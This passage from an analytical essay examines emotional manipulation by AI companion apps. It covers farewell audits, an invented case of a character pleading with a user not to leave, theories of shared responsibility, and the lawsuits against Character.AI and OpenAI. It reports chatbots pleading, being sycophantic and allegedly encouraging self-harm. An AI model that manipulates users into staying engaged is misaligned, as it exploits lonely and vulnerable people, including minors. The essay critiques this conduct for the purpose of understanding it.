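Nobody has measured how many of the excluded teenagers moved to the new apps. Seewa and OpenCharacter are small compared with Character.AI, which has millions of users. The Bureau cites an analysis that found between 46 and 91 million monthly visits from the UK to 110 companion sites, but this includes adults and doesn't compare traffic before and after the ban. Some of the teenagers may have stayed by lying about their age, switched to ChatGPT or lost interest. The ban did a lot of good if most of them lost interest, but it may have made things worse for them if most moved to sites with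 no moderation.

Character.AI deliberately turned customers away, which counts against the structural account that the market leaves companies no choice. A defender of that account can answer that lawsuits had made those customers too expensive to keep, which is probably partly true. But if every restriction and every failure to restrict counts as a response to incentives, no company's decision could disprove the account, so it has to predict which designs will spread to be useful.

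### Companies that chose otherwise

Flourish, whose character never tried to stop a user from leaving, is a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, where many American companies register, such a corporation's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. This gives managers some protection from investors who object to letting users leave.

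Public benefit corporation status doesn't force companies to let users leave. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance between profit and public benefit, so a user who feels manipulated cannot. OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the same month it announced mature content for verified adults. A company like Flourish, which had no advertising or paid extras at the time of the audit, has little financial reason to keep users from leaving. Its behavior would be more telling once it depended on them for money.

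Another way out is to find different customers. Consumer products fell from 69.7% of MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2025 to 36.6% in the first half of 2026, according to *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* (卜, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. Sales to businesses and developers grew eightfold. MiniMax could therefore afford to make Talkie less clingy. It could also keep Talkie as it is, since consumer revenue doubled over the same period. That revenue includes the video generator, so it doesn't show how Talkie itself was doing.

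Manipulation can also drive customers away, in which case the profit motive should discourage it. In the invented example, if pleading with users raised monthly churn from 10% to 12%, the value of a subscriber would fall from $100 to $83. Yet competition has not eliminated pleading and physical restraint, the two tactics that most annoyed people in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues.

Perhaps people who say they would quit don't, or farewells are too small a part of the product for competition to change them. Even so, commercial pressure explains the paywalls and daily rewards much better than it explains the farewells. All five audited apps sold their own currency, and a company can see within days what a paywall or a daily reward earns. It may never have checked what it earns when a character responds to a goodbye by grabbing the user's arm.

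## How responsibility divides among designers, firms, investors and users

If the structural account is closer to the truth, companion companies that make money in the same way should end up with similar products, whoever runs them. Under the belief-based account, products should differ widely even where the incentives are alike.

### What the farewell rates can show

The closest thing to a test is *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 audit of how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements and sold premium add-ons, but their characters gave manipulative replies to 59%, 57% and 13.5% of goodbyes, respectively. Replika and Character.AI, which sold add-ons but carried no advertisements, fell in between. With 200 replies per app, the margin of error is about seven percentage points for PolyBuzz and five for Chai, so chance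 can't explain the gap between them.

Similar incentives therefore went with very different farewells, which suggests that incentives alone don't determine how an app responds to a goodbye. The people at Chai and PolyBuzz may have had different beliefs about goodbyes, but nobody has asked them. Chai may also have used a different model, or its users may have written gentler characters. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from optimisation, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning, and whether designers know how common the replies are. Some of the variation could be accidental rather than a result of incentives or beliefs.

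The screens seem to fit the structural account better. Rauh and colleagues found between 50 and 63 dark patterns in each of five apps from different companies. But the two audits share only Replika, so one can't check whether the companies that copied each other's paywalls handled farewells differently.

Flourish gave no manipulative replies, but this doesn't show that beliefs were the cause. The app differed from the other five in both purpose and revenue model, and either difference could explain the result. To separate them, a researcher would need to test a wellness app that relies on income from paid extras, or a romance app that earns nothing from use, and the audit included neither.

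Following one company through a change would be more informative. If Flourish began charging for extras under the same management and its characters started pleading with users to stay, that would be evidence that the pleading comes from how the company makes money. If an app changed hands, kept its prices and stopped pleading, that would be evidence that it comes from the beliefs of the people in charge. The sale of OpenCharacter could have been such a case if someone had recorded its characters' farewells beforehand.

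The accounts may also be harder to separate than they look, because investors favor founders with certain beliefs. A founder who sincerely thinks attachment is good for people will raise money more easily than one who worries about it. She builds the product she does because of her belief, and millions of people use it because investors prefer to fund founders who think as she does.

### One reply and six people

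Even a complete explanation of why companions plead would not establish who is to blame. In an invented case, a woman tells a companion character called Adrian at half past eleven that she is going to bed. He answers, "Please don't go. I can't bear the nights without you." She stays for another twenty minutes and is tired at work the next day. At least six people helped to bring about Adrian's reply, though no one at the company wrote it.

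| Person | Knew | Controlled | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, who trained the model to favour replies that users answer | That the last reply in every conversation counts as a failure; she had not thought about goodbyes | The training signal | Her salary and a good review |
| Manager, who approved the new version after an A/B test | That retention rose; he had read some of the winning replies, including pleas | Whether the version went out | A bonus tied to retention |
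| Executive, who set a target of raising day-30 retention from 20% to 25% | The retention figures, and news stories about clingy companions | The target, and what else the company measures | Shares worth more |
| Investor, who paid for growth and sits on the board | The retention figures | What she asks the company to report, and whether she invests again | A stake worth more |
| Adrian's author, another user, who made him devoted and jealous | That people enjoy jealous characters; nothing about the training | Adrian's description | Popularity in the app's catalogue |
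| The woman who stayed | That Adrian is software, but not why he pleads | Whether she closes the app | Twenty minutes of company, at the cost of sleep |

On the belief-based account, the manager and the executive are mainly to blame because they could have decided otherwise. They can also be blamed on the structural account, since explaining why many companies do something doesn't rule out blaming the people who do it. This holds even though the structural account seems to shift blame to the investor, or to nobody, because one can't blame a market.

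### The problem of many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson calls cases like Adrian's "the problem of many hands". He wrote about the problem within government in *The Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and extended it in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) to oil spills, bank failures and other disasters to which many people contributed. If we blame only individuals, we may punish people who could not have prevented the harm, but blaming only the organisation treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally excused.

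Thompson argues for keeping the ordinary tests of responsibility and applying them more persistently. A person is responsible for an outcome if her act or omission helped cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses her only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a mistake he did not foresee if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

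The manager is the most responsible by these criteria because he had read the pleas, could have stopped the release, and earned a bonus from it. The engineer never thought about goodbyes, but she chose a signal that treats every ended conversation as a failure, and she could easily have foreseen that it might produce replies that discourage users from leaving. She also had an alternative, a reward for replies that users didn't ask to replace, which improved retention in Chai's tests without penalising replies that simply said good night. How much blame she deserves depends on whether she had heard of such alternatives and whether anyone gave her time to try them.

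The executive might say he had no choice, because investors expect growth. Thompson thinks people who say this usually mean they did not choose their options. He compares them with Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still decides, and we judge him by the alternatives he had. The executive could have kept his target and told staff not to reach it by delaying people who wanted to leave. His company probably would not have gone bankrupt without the extra twenty minutes.

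Thompson also advises describing the outcome precisely. Nobody in the table caused "loneliness among users", but if the outcome is that the company released a version without checking how it responds to goodbyes, the manager and the executive are obvious candidates for responsibility. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The Adrian case looks fragmented because the engineer answers for the signal, the manager for the release, and the executive for a target with no limits.

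The main objection to this approach is that the individual shares of blame may not add up to the whole harm. If a million users get such a reply every night, the total harm could be large, while each employee's lapse remains ordinary carelessness. Thompson accepts that even after we have blamed everyone as far as is fair, the harm can exceed the sum of what the individuals did. His remedy is to make particular people responsible for finding future defects in how the organisation works and getting them fixed. At Adrian's company, one person would be in charge of how characters respond to goodbyes, and everybody would know whom to ask if the pleading continued.

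That is sensible, but it does not address the harm already done. Thompson himself points out another difficulty. The overseer has to be independent, so that nobody can pressure her, but she also has to know the organisation well, which usually comes from working inside it. An employee who understands the reward model, for example, may depend on the manager for her next promotion.

### Taking part without making a difference

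The engineer can also say in her defence that Adrian was jealous before she trained anything, and that if she had chosen a gentler signal, a colleague might have changed it back. Perhaps the woman would have received the same plea without the engineer's work.

Kutz (2000), in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, argues that defences of this sort would leave nobody responsible for what people do together, because large organisations do most of the serious harm in modern life and single members rarely change the result. He proposes a Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer discusses in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. Under it, anyone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is responsible for what the whole group does, because they meant to play a part in a shared project, even if the project would have gone ahead without them.

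One of Kutz's examples is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that they go into land mines as well as ordinary consumer goods. Even if she dislikes the land mines, she is complicit in making them if she continues to do her part. The principle in *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz 2000) sets only a threshold. Someone who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable "in some form", and the form depends on her position. A bystander, a victim and a colleague may be entitled to respond to her in different ways.

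But participation depends on how one describes the project. Everyone at Adrian's company is trying to raise retention. If the project is "keep people talking by whatever works", pleading is part of it and the engineer is complicit. If the project is "make characters that people like", the plea is an unfortunate side effect. Pauer-Studer presses this objection. People facing blame choose the flattering description, and some deceive themselves so well that they feel no conflict. An account that depends on what they are thinking makes it too easy for them to avoid blame.

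She proposes asking whether an employee's account of their job makes sense given the organisation's rules and aims. This test works fairly well here. The engineer may sincerely describe her work as improving the quality of replies. But if the company measures quality by whether users stay, her description leaves out the purpose of the work. One can establish that from the company's documents without knowing what she was thinking.

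Kutz's principle is harder to apply to the investor. She intends the company to grow and has never seen a transcript, so it is doubtful that she is participating in manipulation at all. Kutz separately discusses the problem of people who help with a wrong without meaning to promote it. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would expand the principle to cover people who participate knowingly. The expanded principle would clearly cover the manager, whatever he says he intended, but it would cover the investor only if she knew about the pleas.

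### The investor and the duty to change things

Iris Marion Young developed her theory for people in the investor's position, who are connected to an injustice but far away from it. In her example, the clothing industry, factory owners who beat or cheat workers are guilty in the ordinary sense, under what she calls the liability model. But retailers and shoppers also keep the system going, mostly by following normal rules. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, argues that it is usually wrong to blame them for the working conditions, but also wrong to let them disclaim any connection to those conditions. She holds that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a duty to help change it. This duty is forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together.

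Young thinks people's responsibilities differ. A review of her unfinished book *Responsibility for Justice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists four things that affect what we can ask of someone: her power over the problem, her privilege, her interest in change, and her ability to act with others. An investor has a lot of power because companies care about what their investors ask to see. Her duty would be to ask what happens to users, and to push for the same question to be asked at the other companies she funds.

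Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, reply that Young gives up on blame too early. They think someone can be liable for a harm she didn't intend if she could reasonably have foreseen it and could have avoided contributing to it without great sacrifice. They add that part of her responsibility may be to find out more about what she is connected to. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* similarly argues that Young's model leads us to play down the guilt of American voters who kept the Iraq war going by re-electing George W. Bush.

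Barry and Macdonald seem right about the investor. She put money into a company whose customers are often lonely, watched one metric rise, and never asked how the company was raising it, though she could have done so in an email. Young's duty without blame fits much better for a small shareholder who holds the company through a pension fund.

Young's theory may also not apply to pleading characters at all. She defines structural injustice as a systematic threat of domination or deprivation to large groups of people. Sweatshops easily meet that definition, but a character that pleads with a user who says good night probably doesn't, especially as the trials so far have found no clear harm to the average user. The theory better fits the conditions Muldoon and Parke describe, in which cuts to services leave people lonely and companies profit from their loneliness.

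### The author and the woman who stayed

Adrian's author made him jealous because she and other people enjoy jealous men in stories, and that is no worse than writing a jealous man in a novel. She didn't choose the training signal, and only the company can make the app treat a real goodbye differently from a line of dialogue. She is responsible for Adrian's jealousy, but the company is responsible for using it on someone who has stopped role-playing.

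Her share of the responsibility depends on what she writes and what she gains from it. If she had told Adrian never to let anybody leave, so that the catalogue would promote the character for its long chats, she would be doing what the executive does, on a smaller scale. Some characters are also dangerous whatever the app does with them. Someone who writes a character that seeks a "perfect suicide partner", like the one the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found, can't use the company's training methods as an excuse.

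The woman who stayed did nothing wrong by answering, whether she was curious or merely polite. Within limits, an adult is responsible for when she goes to bed, but it would be odd for the company to make that argument after selecting the reply because it keeps people up.

If the company trains on recent conversations, her answer also makes the next plea slightly more likely. Thousands of users contribute to the pleading in this way. They help cause it but aren't participants in Kutz's sense, because they don't intend to train anything and most don't know they are doing so.

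Young holds that victims of an injustice can share the duty to change it, since they have the strongest interest in doing so and often know most about it. In her theory, this does not reduce what others owe. Companion users have some power when they act together, as Replika's customers showed when they got erotic role-play back. They could presumably also have demanded characters that don't pressure them to stay when they say goodbye. But protesting is a lot to ask of users who fear that they may lose their companion if they do, and they can hardly owe more than its designers.

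### "The model did it"

Training can produce pleas that nobody intended, so this excuse is often accurate about what caused them. Even a conscientious engineer could release a character that pleads. Zinke-Wehlmann concludes that making designers more aware won't solve the problem by itself, and that organisations and regulators have to act too.

As an excuse, though, it is a plea of ignorance, so Thompson's test applies. The manager can't claim ignorance because he had read the replies. For the others, the question is whether they should have expected something of the kind. Perhaps they shouldn't have in the early days of these products, but that has been hard to argue since 2025. De Freitas and colleagues published their list of six tactics partly so that product managers could audit their own apps, and those managers could send their own characters a few hundred goodbyes in an afternoon.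 Babel and colleagues call it a "sin of omission" when designers never consider what humanlike features do to people.

Surprise is also an excuse for only a limited time. A company that learns what its characters write and leaves them unchanged has chosen that behaviour, regardless of who or what first produced it. Surprise may partly excuse the three days before OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but it would not have excused keeping the update for a year.

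### "A rival would have done it"

The excuse that someone else would have done the same can refer to a colleague, such as another engineer who would have picked the same signal, or to the market as a whole. Thompson replies to both versions that if the excuse works for one person, it works for everyone who would have replaced her, and then no one is responsible for something that somebody certainly did. Barry and Macdonald describe ten people pushing a rock down a hill onto a car, when five could have managed it. All ten can owe the owner for the damage, even though no single one of them was needed.

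The factual premise is also weaker than it sounds because, judging by the farewell rates, some rivals would not have done it or would have done it much less.

In a more serious version of the argument, the executive makes Adrian accept goodbyes, users move to a clingier app, and the company loses money while the users are no better off. Something like this may have happened when Character.AI shut out teenagers and small developers tried to recruit them. If so, restraint achieves less than one would hope and is unfair to the company that shows it.

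But this argument needs evidence that restraint is expensive. Young describes factory owners close to insolvency who can't raise wages because competitors would undercut them. Their excuse has some force because wages are a large part of their costs. No companion company has shown that it would go out of business if its characters simply said goodbye when users wanted to leave. Giving up paywalls and daily rewards may be more expensive.

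### Whether structure reduces blame

Commercial pressure reduces a person's blame when it leaves her without reasonable alternatives or keeps her from knowing what is going on. It might do both to a junior engineer who needs the job to keep her visa, works to a target someone else set and never sees users' chat transcripts, but it does neither to the firm's executives. Its effect therefore has to be judged person by person, and pointing to bad incentives in general is not enough to excuse a particular person.

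Looking at structure usually adds people to the list of those responsible without removing anyone. Young makes this point about the thugs who beat factory workers and the multinational that buys the clothes. Convicting the thugs or criticising the multinational doesn't clear the other. Sharing blame doesn't reduce each person's part in it, so the manager who read the pleas and released them is no less at fault because an investor also failed to ask questions.

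Thompson thinks that explanations that mention only structure are a poor guide for later officials, who need to know which decisions were mistakes. Thompson's example is the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Critics accused it of a "no fault" theory of government. An account of companion products that blames only the attention economy would be just as little help to the next manager who has to decide what to do about a test result.

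Much of what looks like a fixed constraint to people lower down is also a decision by someone above them. An executive chose the retention target that an engineer has to meet, and investors chose the growth figures they ask the executive for. At each level, someone could have eased the pressure on the people below. The exception is competition between companies, which none of them chose and none can end alone. Young notes that this is the usual argument for labour standards enforced by the state, which let a decent employer treat workers well without fear that a less scrupulous one will undersell him.

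## Whom courts and regulators have pursued

Courts judge only the parties that have been sued, and only under the legal theories the plaintiffs put forward. Families and officials have mostly sued companies, sometimes along with their founders or a technology supplier, and very rarely investors. The best-known suit over a companion product was settled before anyone decided whether the product had caused the harm.

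### The company: Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI for ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its two founders and Google. She later described the case to a US Senate subcommittee and attached the main court papers to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025).

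Garcia alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human, win children's trust and keep them talking. According to her complaint, one character told Sewell to stay faithful to her, others engaged in sexual role-play with him, and one presented itself as a licensed therapist. At the time, the app was rated as suitable for ages 12 and up.

The company asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could amount to a violation of the law. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed one claim and let the others go ahead.

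| Claim | What Garcia alleged | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Humanlike mannerisms, no age checks, no way to report or filter content | Continues, but not for ideas expressed in the app |
| Negligence | The company released an app that it could foresee would harm people | Continues |
| Breach of a child-protection law | Characters simulated sexual activity with a minor | Continues |
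| Failure to warn | Parents did not know about the dangers | Continues |
| Deceptive and unfair practices | Characters claimed to be real people or therapists | Continues |
| Unjust enrichment | The company kept Sewell's fees and personal data | Continues |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The company's conduct was outrageous | Dismissed |

A defective-design claim holds a maker liable for harm caused by a dangerously designed product. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, which would avoid much of the argument over what each employee knew. But strict liability applies only to products, and courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service rather than a product.

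Conway treated the app as a product "so far as" the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. She relied partly on a Florida case in which an injured man claimed that the design of the ride-hailing app Lyft had distracted a driver. In her view, Sewell's harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

The law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction "completely nonsensical" in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He goes too far, since a missing age check is easy to separate from anything a character writes. But his objection works well against claims about clingy farewells. A plaintiff would probably do better to challenge the training that makes a model favour replies like "I exist solely for you" than to challenge the reply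 itself, because the training is a design decision and the reply is expression.

A maker can also be liable for failure to warn if a warning would have prevented the injury. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. The company objected that she had not shown that she monitored his technology use or usually read warnings, but Conway found no rule requiring her to show this. Goldman asks whether a parent who didn't use the app would have seen a warning in it.

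Florida's law on deceptive and unfair practices requires a deceptive act or unfair practice that causes actual damage. Conway accepted that the humanlike design could have deceived and harmed Sewell, because he allegedly believed the characters were real. But she noted that the complaint did not allege that he believed the therapist characters were licensed. An adult who knows her companion is software would have more trouble making this kind of deception claim, even if the character manipulated her.

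For negligence, Garcia had to show that the company owed Sewell a duty of care. Florida law ordinarily imposes a duty to prevent suicide on someone with custody of the person, such as a hospital, and the company had no custody of Sewell. Conway instead found a duty because the company had created a foreseeable risk and could control it. She dismissed the emotional distress claim because such claims typically require offensive physical contact, and because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell, not his mother.

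In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not disclose. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Conway's order shows that such claims can survive an early challenge, but it does not bind other courts.

### Kentucky's suit and the bankruptcy

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders in the same month. A state enforcing consumer law can seek penalties for a company's conduct towards many users without proving what caused one child's death. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state pleads five counts and asks for $2,000 per wilful violation. It alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for young users although the characters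 manipulated them and sent them sexual messages and material about self-harm. The state also accuses the company of gathering data on children without their parents' permission.

In October 2026, Kentucky made public some previously redacted details in its lawsuit over Character.AI. In the new filing, the state alleges that Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, Reuters). According to Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, the conversations took place in 2025 and some of the users were allegedly children, though the circumstances remain unclear.

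In March 2025, a user allegedly emailed the company's help centre to report that a character had told them to end their life. This email may matter more than the transcripts. If the allegation is true, the company had a specific warning several months after Garcia's lawsuit had given it a general one. What it did with the email would be good evidence of whether it was indifferent.

Four days after the Reuters report, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

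Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits. States can usually continue to enforce consumer law, but they can't simply collect a penalty ahead of other creditors. The penalties may be large for a bankrupt company. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.ai's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). At Kentucky's rate, penalties for 10,000 proven violations would total the same amount.

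A coalition of 40 attorneys general has asked for consumer protections in any sale of Character.AI. The company holds private conversations about users' mental health and relationships, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), and a buyer could want that data. The company says in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform will close if nobody makes a suitable bid. Users would then lose their companions.

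### Replika, OpenAI and the regulators

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million in 2025 for data protection violations, not for emotional manipulation. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no way of checking users' ages when the Garante first intervened in February 2023. It also found fault with the age checks Luka added later.

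The Garante had mentioned risks to children and emotionally fragile people in 2023, but data protection law gave it simpler grounds for a fine. Eugenia Kuyda's statement that Replika was for adults only is also weaker evidence of her good intentions, because the Garante found that for a time the company had no effective means of enforcing that rule.

A complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, dealt more directly with manipulation. The Tech Justice Law Project and two youth advocacy groups made it public in January 2025, alleging that Replika used deceptive marketing to attract vulnerable people and then encouraged them to become emotionally dependent. Such a complaint is only a request for an investigation, and the FTC does not have to act on it.

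The FTC can pursue unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Consumers don't have to believe anything false, so the test could cover a character that pressures someone who knows it is software. Substantial injury would be hard to prove, however, because research trials so far have found little harm.

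In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not Luka, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters, and test for harm. The answers could reveal more about what companies measure than any outside audit, but in an inquiry of this kind the FTC is not accusing anyone of breaking the law.

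The FTC's 2026 subpoenas are part of a different investigation, into possible consumer protection violations by Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) describes demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC later sought testimony from Anthropic's executives. Neither the inquiry nor the subpoenas appear to have led to a public case against the maker of a companion product.

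State officials have moved faster. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, chiefly for claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it allegedly was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. If courts accept that argument against a general assistant, it should apply even more clearly to products sold for their emotional qualities. OpenAI could argue in its defence that it called the behaviour of its sycophantic update a mistake and withdrew the model.

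### Founders and chief executives

Founders and shareholders aren't normally liable for their company's wrongs. One way to hold them liable is to "pierce the corporate veil", which in Florida means showing that they dominated the company, misused its separate legal form, and caused the injury by doing so. Another is to show that they took part in the wrongdoing themselves.

In *Garcia*, the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, first argued that a Florida court had no power over them because they had no relevant ties to the state. Garcia replied that the company was their "alter ego", so its ties to Florida counted as theirs. Conway left the question open and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence, after which the founders could renew their motions.

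Shazeer renewed his in August 2025. In a sworn statement attached to Garcia's testimony, he said the company had its own board, accounts and offices, and about 150 employees by the time he left. He also said he became a minority shareholder when the investment led by Andreessen Horowitz closed in about March 2023, the month before Sewell joined the app. His lawyers argued that even founding a company to develop an unsafe product would not count as misusing the company's legal form.

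Garcia's lawyers described him as the majority shareholder and sole director, with absolute control. They quoted him saying on a podcast that the founders had decided to "just build this thing and launch as fast as we can". They argued that he had left Google to escape its caution, which he denied under oath. They also argued that he had personally directed the wrongdoing, so the court could reach him without piercing the corporate veil.

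The personal participation theory fits the belief-based account better than veil-piercing does. Veil-piercing depends on how someone used a company, so a founder who kept perfect records could approve manipulative characters and still avoid liability under it. Personal participation, like Thompson's test of moral responsibility, depends on what the founder knew and did. The podcast remark is evidence of haste, not of a plan to exploit lonely users. Much of the testimony that might show what the founders knew remains redacted, and because the case settled, no trial will examine it.

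Kentucky has named both founders again. Florida went further in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and sought to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. The state alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that has driven users to suicide (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). No court has yet held an executive personally liable after a trial for a chatbot's emotional design.

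### Google as a supplier

Google argued that it neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Garcia argued that Google was still liable under two theories. One is that Google manufactured a component of the app. A component supplier can be liable if its part was defective, or if it substantially helped to build the part into a product and doing so made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that the app could not have run without Google's computing power.

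The other theory is aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. Google employees had allegedly warned that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's text, and Google had allegedly declined to release LaMDA, an earlier chatbot that the founders had worked on. Conway held that one could infer from these allegations that Google knew its former engineers were distributing a defective product. She also thought Google's computing services went beyond routine business because Google had allegedly tailored them to the company's needs.

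A warning about chatbots in general does not seem enough to show that Google knew how this app treated teenagers two years later. Goldman notes that either company might have dealt with the problem in the meantime. He also worries that the component theory could make anyone who supplies a model liable for whatever other companies build with it.

Shazeer disputed some of the facts in a sworn statement, saying that the company wrote a new model without Google's proprietary code and bought most of its early computing power from Microsoft and Oracle. But Google's computing contract dates from May 2023, so it covers nearly all the time Sewell used the app. The settlement left these disputes unresolved. They matter to the many small companion companies that build on other firms' models, and to their suppliers.

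### Investors

Google had also invested through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. It argued that investing and providing services did not amount to aiding and abetting. Conway let the claims continue because of the technology and help Google allegedly provided, so her order doesn't show whether investment alone would have been enough. Andreessen Horowitz was not a defendant.

At least one complaint against OpenAI names investors. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son had sued the company, Altman, Microsoft and 20 unnamed employees and investors. The claim against Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, depends on more than its shareholding, because the estate accuses it of approving a model's release despite knowing that safety testing had been cut short. No leading ruling yet establishes when an investor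 is liable for a chatbot's design.

Existing rules make such a claim difficult. A venture fund with one board seat rarely dominates a company enough for a court to pierce the corporate veil. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge, and Conway's order notes that careless or even reckless ignorance is not enough. The investor in Adrian's company watched retention rise without asking how, so she would probably escape liability, although Barry and Macdonald would give her a share of the blame. The knowledge requirement may even give investors a reason not to ask. In her Senate testimony, Garcia urged Congress to protect state laws that could hold investors as well as companies accountable.

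### The free-speech defence

Character Technologies' main defence was the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference, including court judgments. The company argued that its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes the company's motion as saying that courts have often dismissed negligence and product liability claims against media companies over harmful speech, even when the speech allegedly led a minor to suicide.

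Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, as a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a law that discriminated against her young male customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a language model's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects because games communicate ideas, but she thought it had not explained how the two were alike. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI system makes the decision.

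Goldman replies that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question is who is speaking. The free-speech group FIRE calls Conway's analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. It also submitted a *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). But federal defendants have no automatic right to appeal this kind of ruling immediately, and the case settled without an appeals court ruling on the question.

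The critics are probably right that a chatbot's output is speech in the ordinary sense. That would not protect everything the company does, because the law can punish false advertising and fraud, which also consist of words. If the company defends a character's plea as its own expression, it can hardly also dismiss the plea as an accident by the model. As Goldman notes, the company can avoid this problem by relying on users' right to listen, because it then doesn't have to claim that it wrote anything.

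### Choice, causation and later safeguards

Companies can also point out that users choose their companions and often design them. Garcia's lawyers themselves state that Sewell created characters, but Garcia argues in her complaint that the company's model and training data determine most of a custom character's output. The choice defence is weak for a 14-year-old, since the law generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and Garcia cancelled any that Sewell had made. It would be stronger against an adult who had asked for a jealous boyfriend character and enjoyed using it for a year.

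When users write the characters, companies might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Stan reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, though Conway does not discuss it in the order. It is more plausible for a character description written by a user than for replies generated by the company's own model.

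Causation may be the hardest issue at trial. Sewell had been in treatment for anxiety and a mood disorder, and his parents had taken away his phone shortly before his death. A defence lawyer could argue that he was already unwell and used the app to express his distress. Garcia argued that Sewell's decline began after he joined the app, and that his last messages to a character show the connection. The research trials described earlier can't settle this dispute, because they measured average effects on adults over a month and can't establish what happened to one boy. A jury would have to decide from the evidence whether the design more likely than not contributed to his death.

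Families may have trouble obtaining some of that evidence. Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to read her son's final messages because Character Technologies claimed they were confidential trade secrets.

The company has since ended open-ended chats for minors and added tools for users in crisis. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour that Kentucky described, but a few attempts by one journalist are weak evidence that it has stopped. Later safeguards don't excuse earlier harm, but under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use them to prove that the old design was defective, because allowing this would discourage companies from making repairs. She may use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

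Safeguards matter for what a court or regulator should require next. The 40 attorneys general consider Character.AI's restrictions on minors incomplete and easy to get around. The company adopted them voluntarily, so whoever buys it could remove them.

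## What the law requires of the design

A new owner of Character.AI would have to keep any safeguards that a statute requires. American states passed 16 chatbot laws between January and July 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a staff report from JCOTS, a Virginia legislative commission. The strictest rules protect only minors. One reason, according to JCOTS, is that a White House order discourages states from regulating AI but exempts child safety, which led several states to focus on minors.

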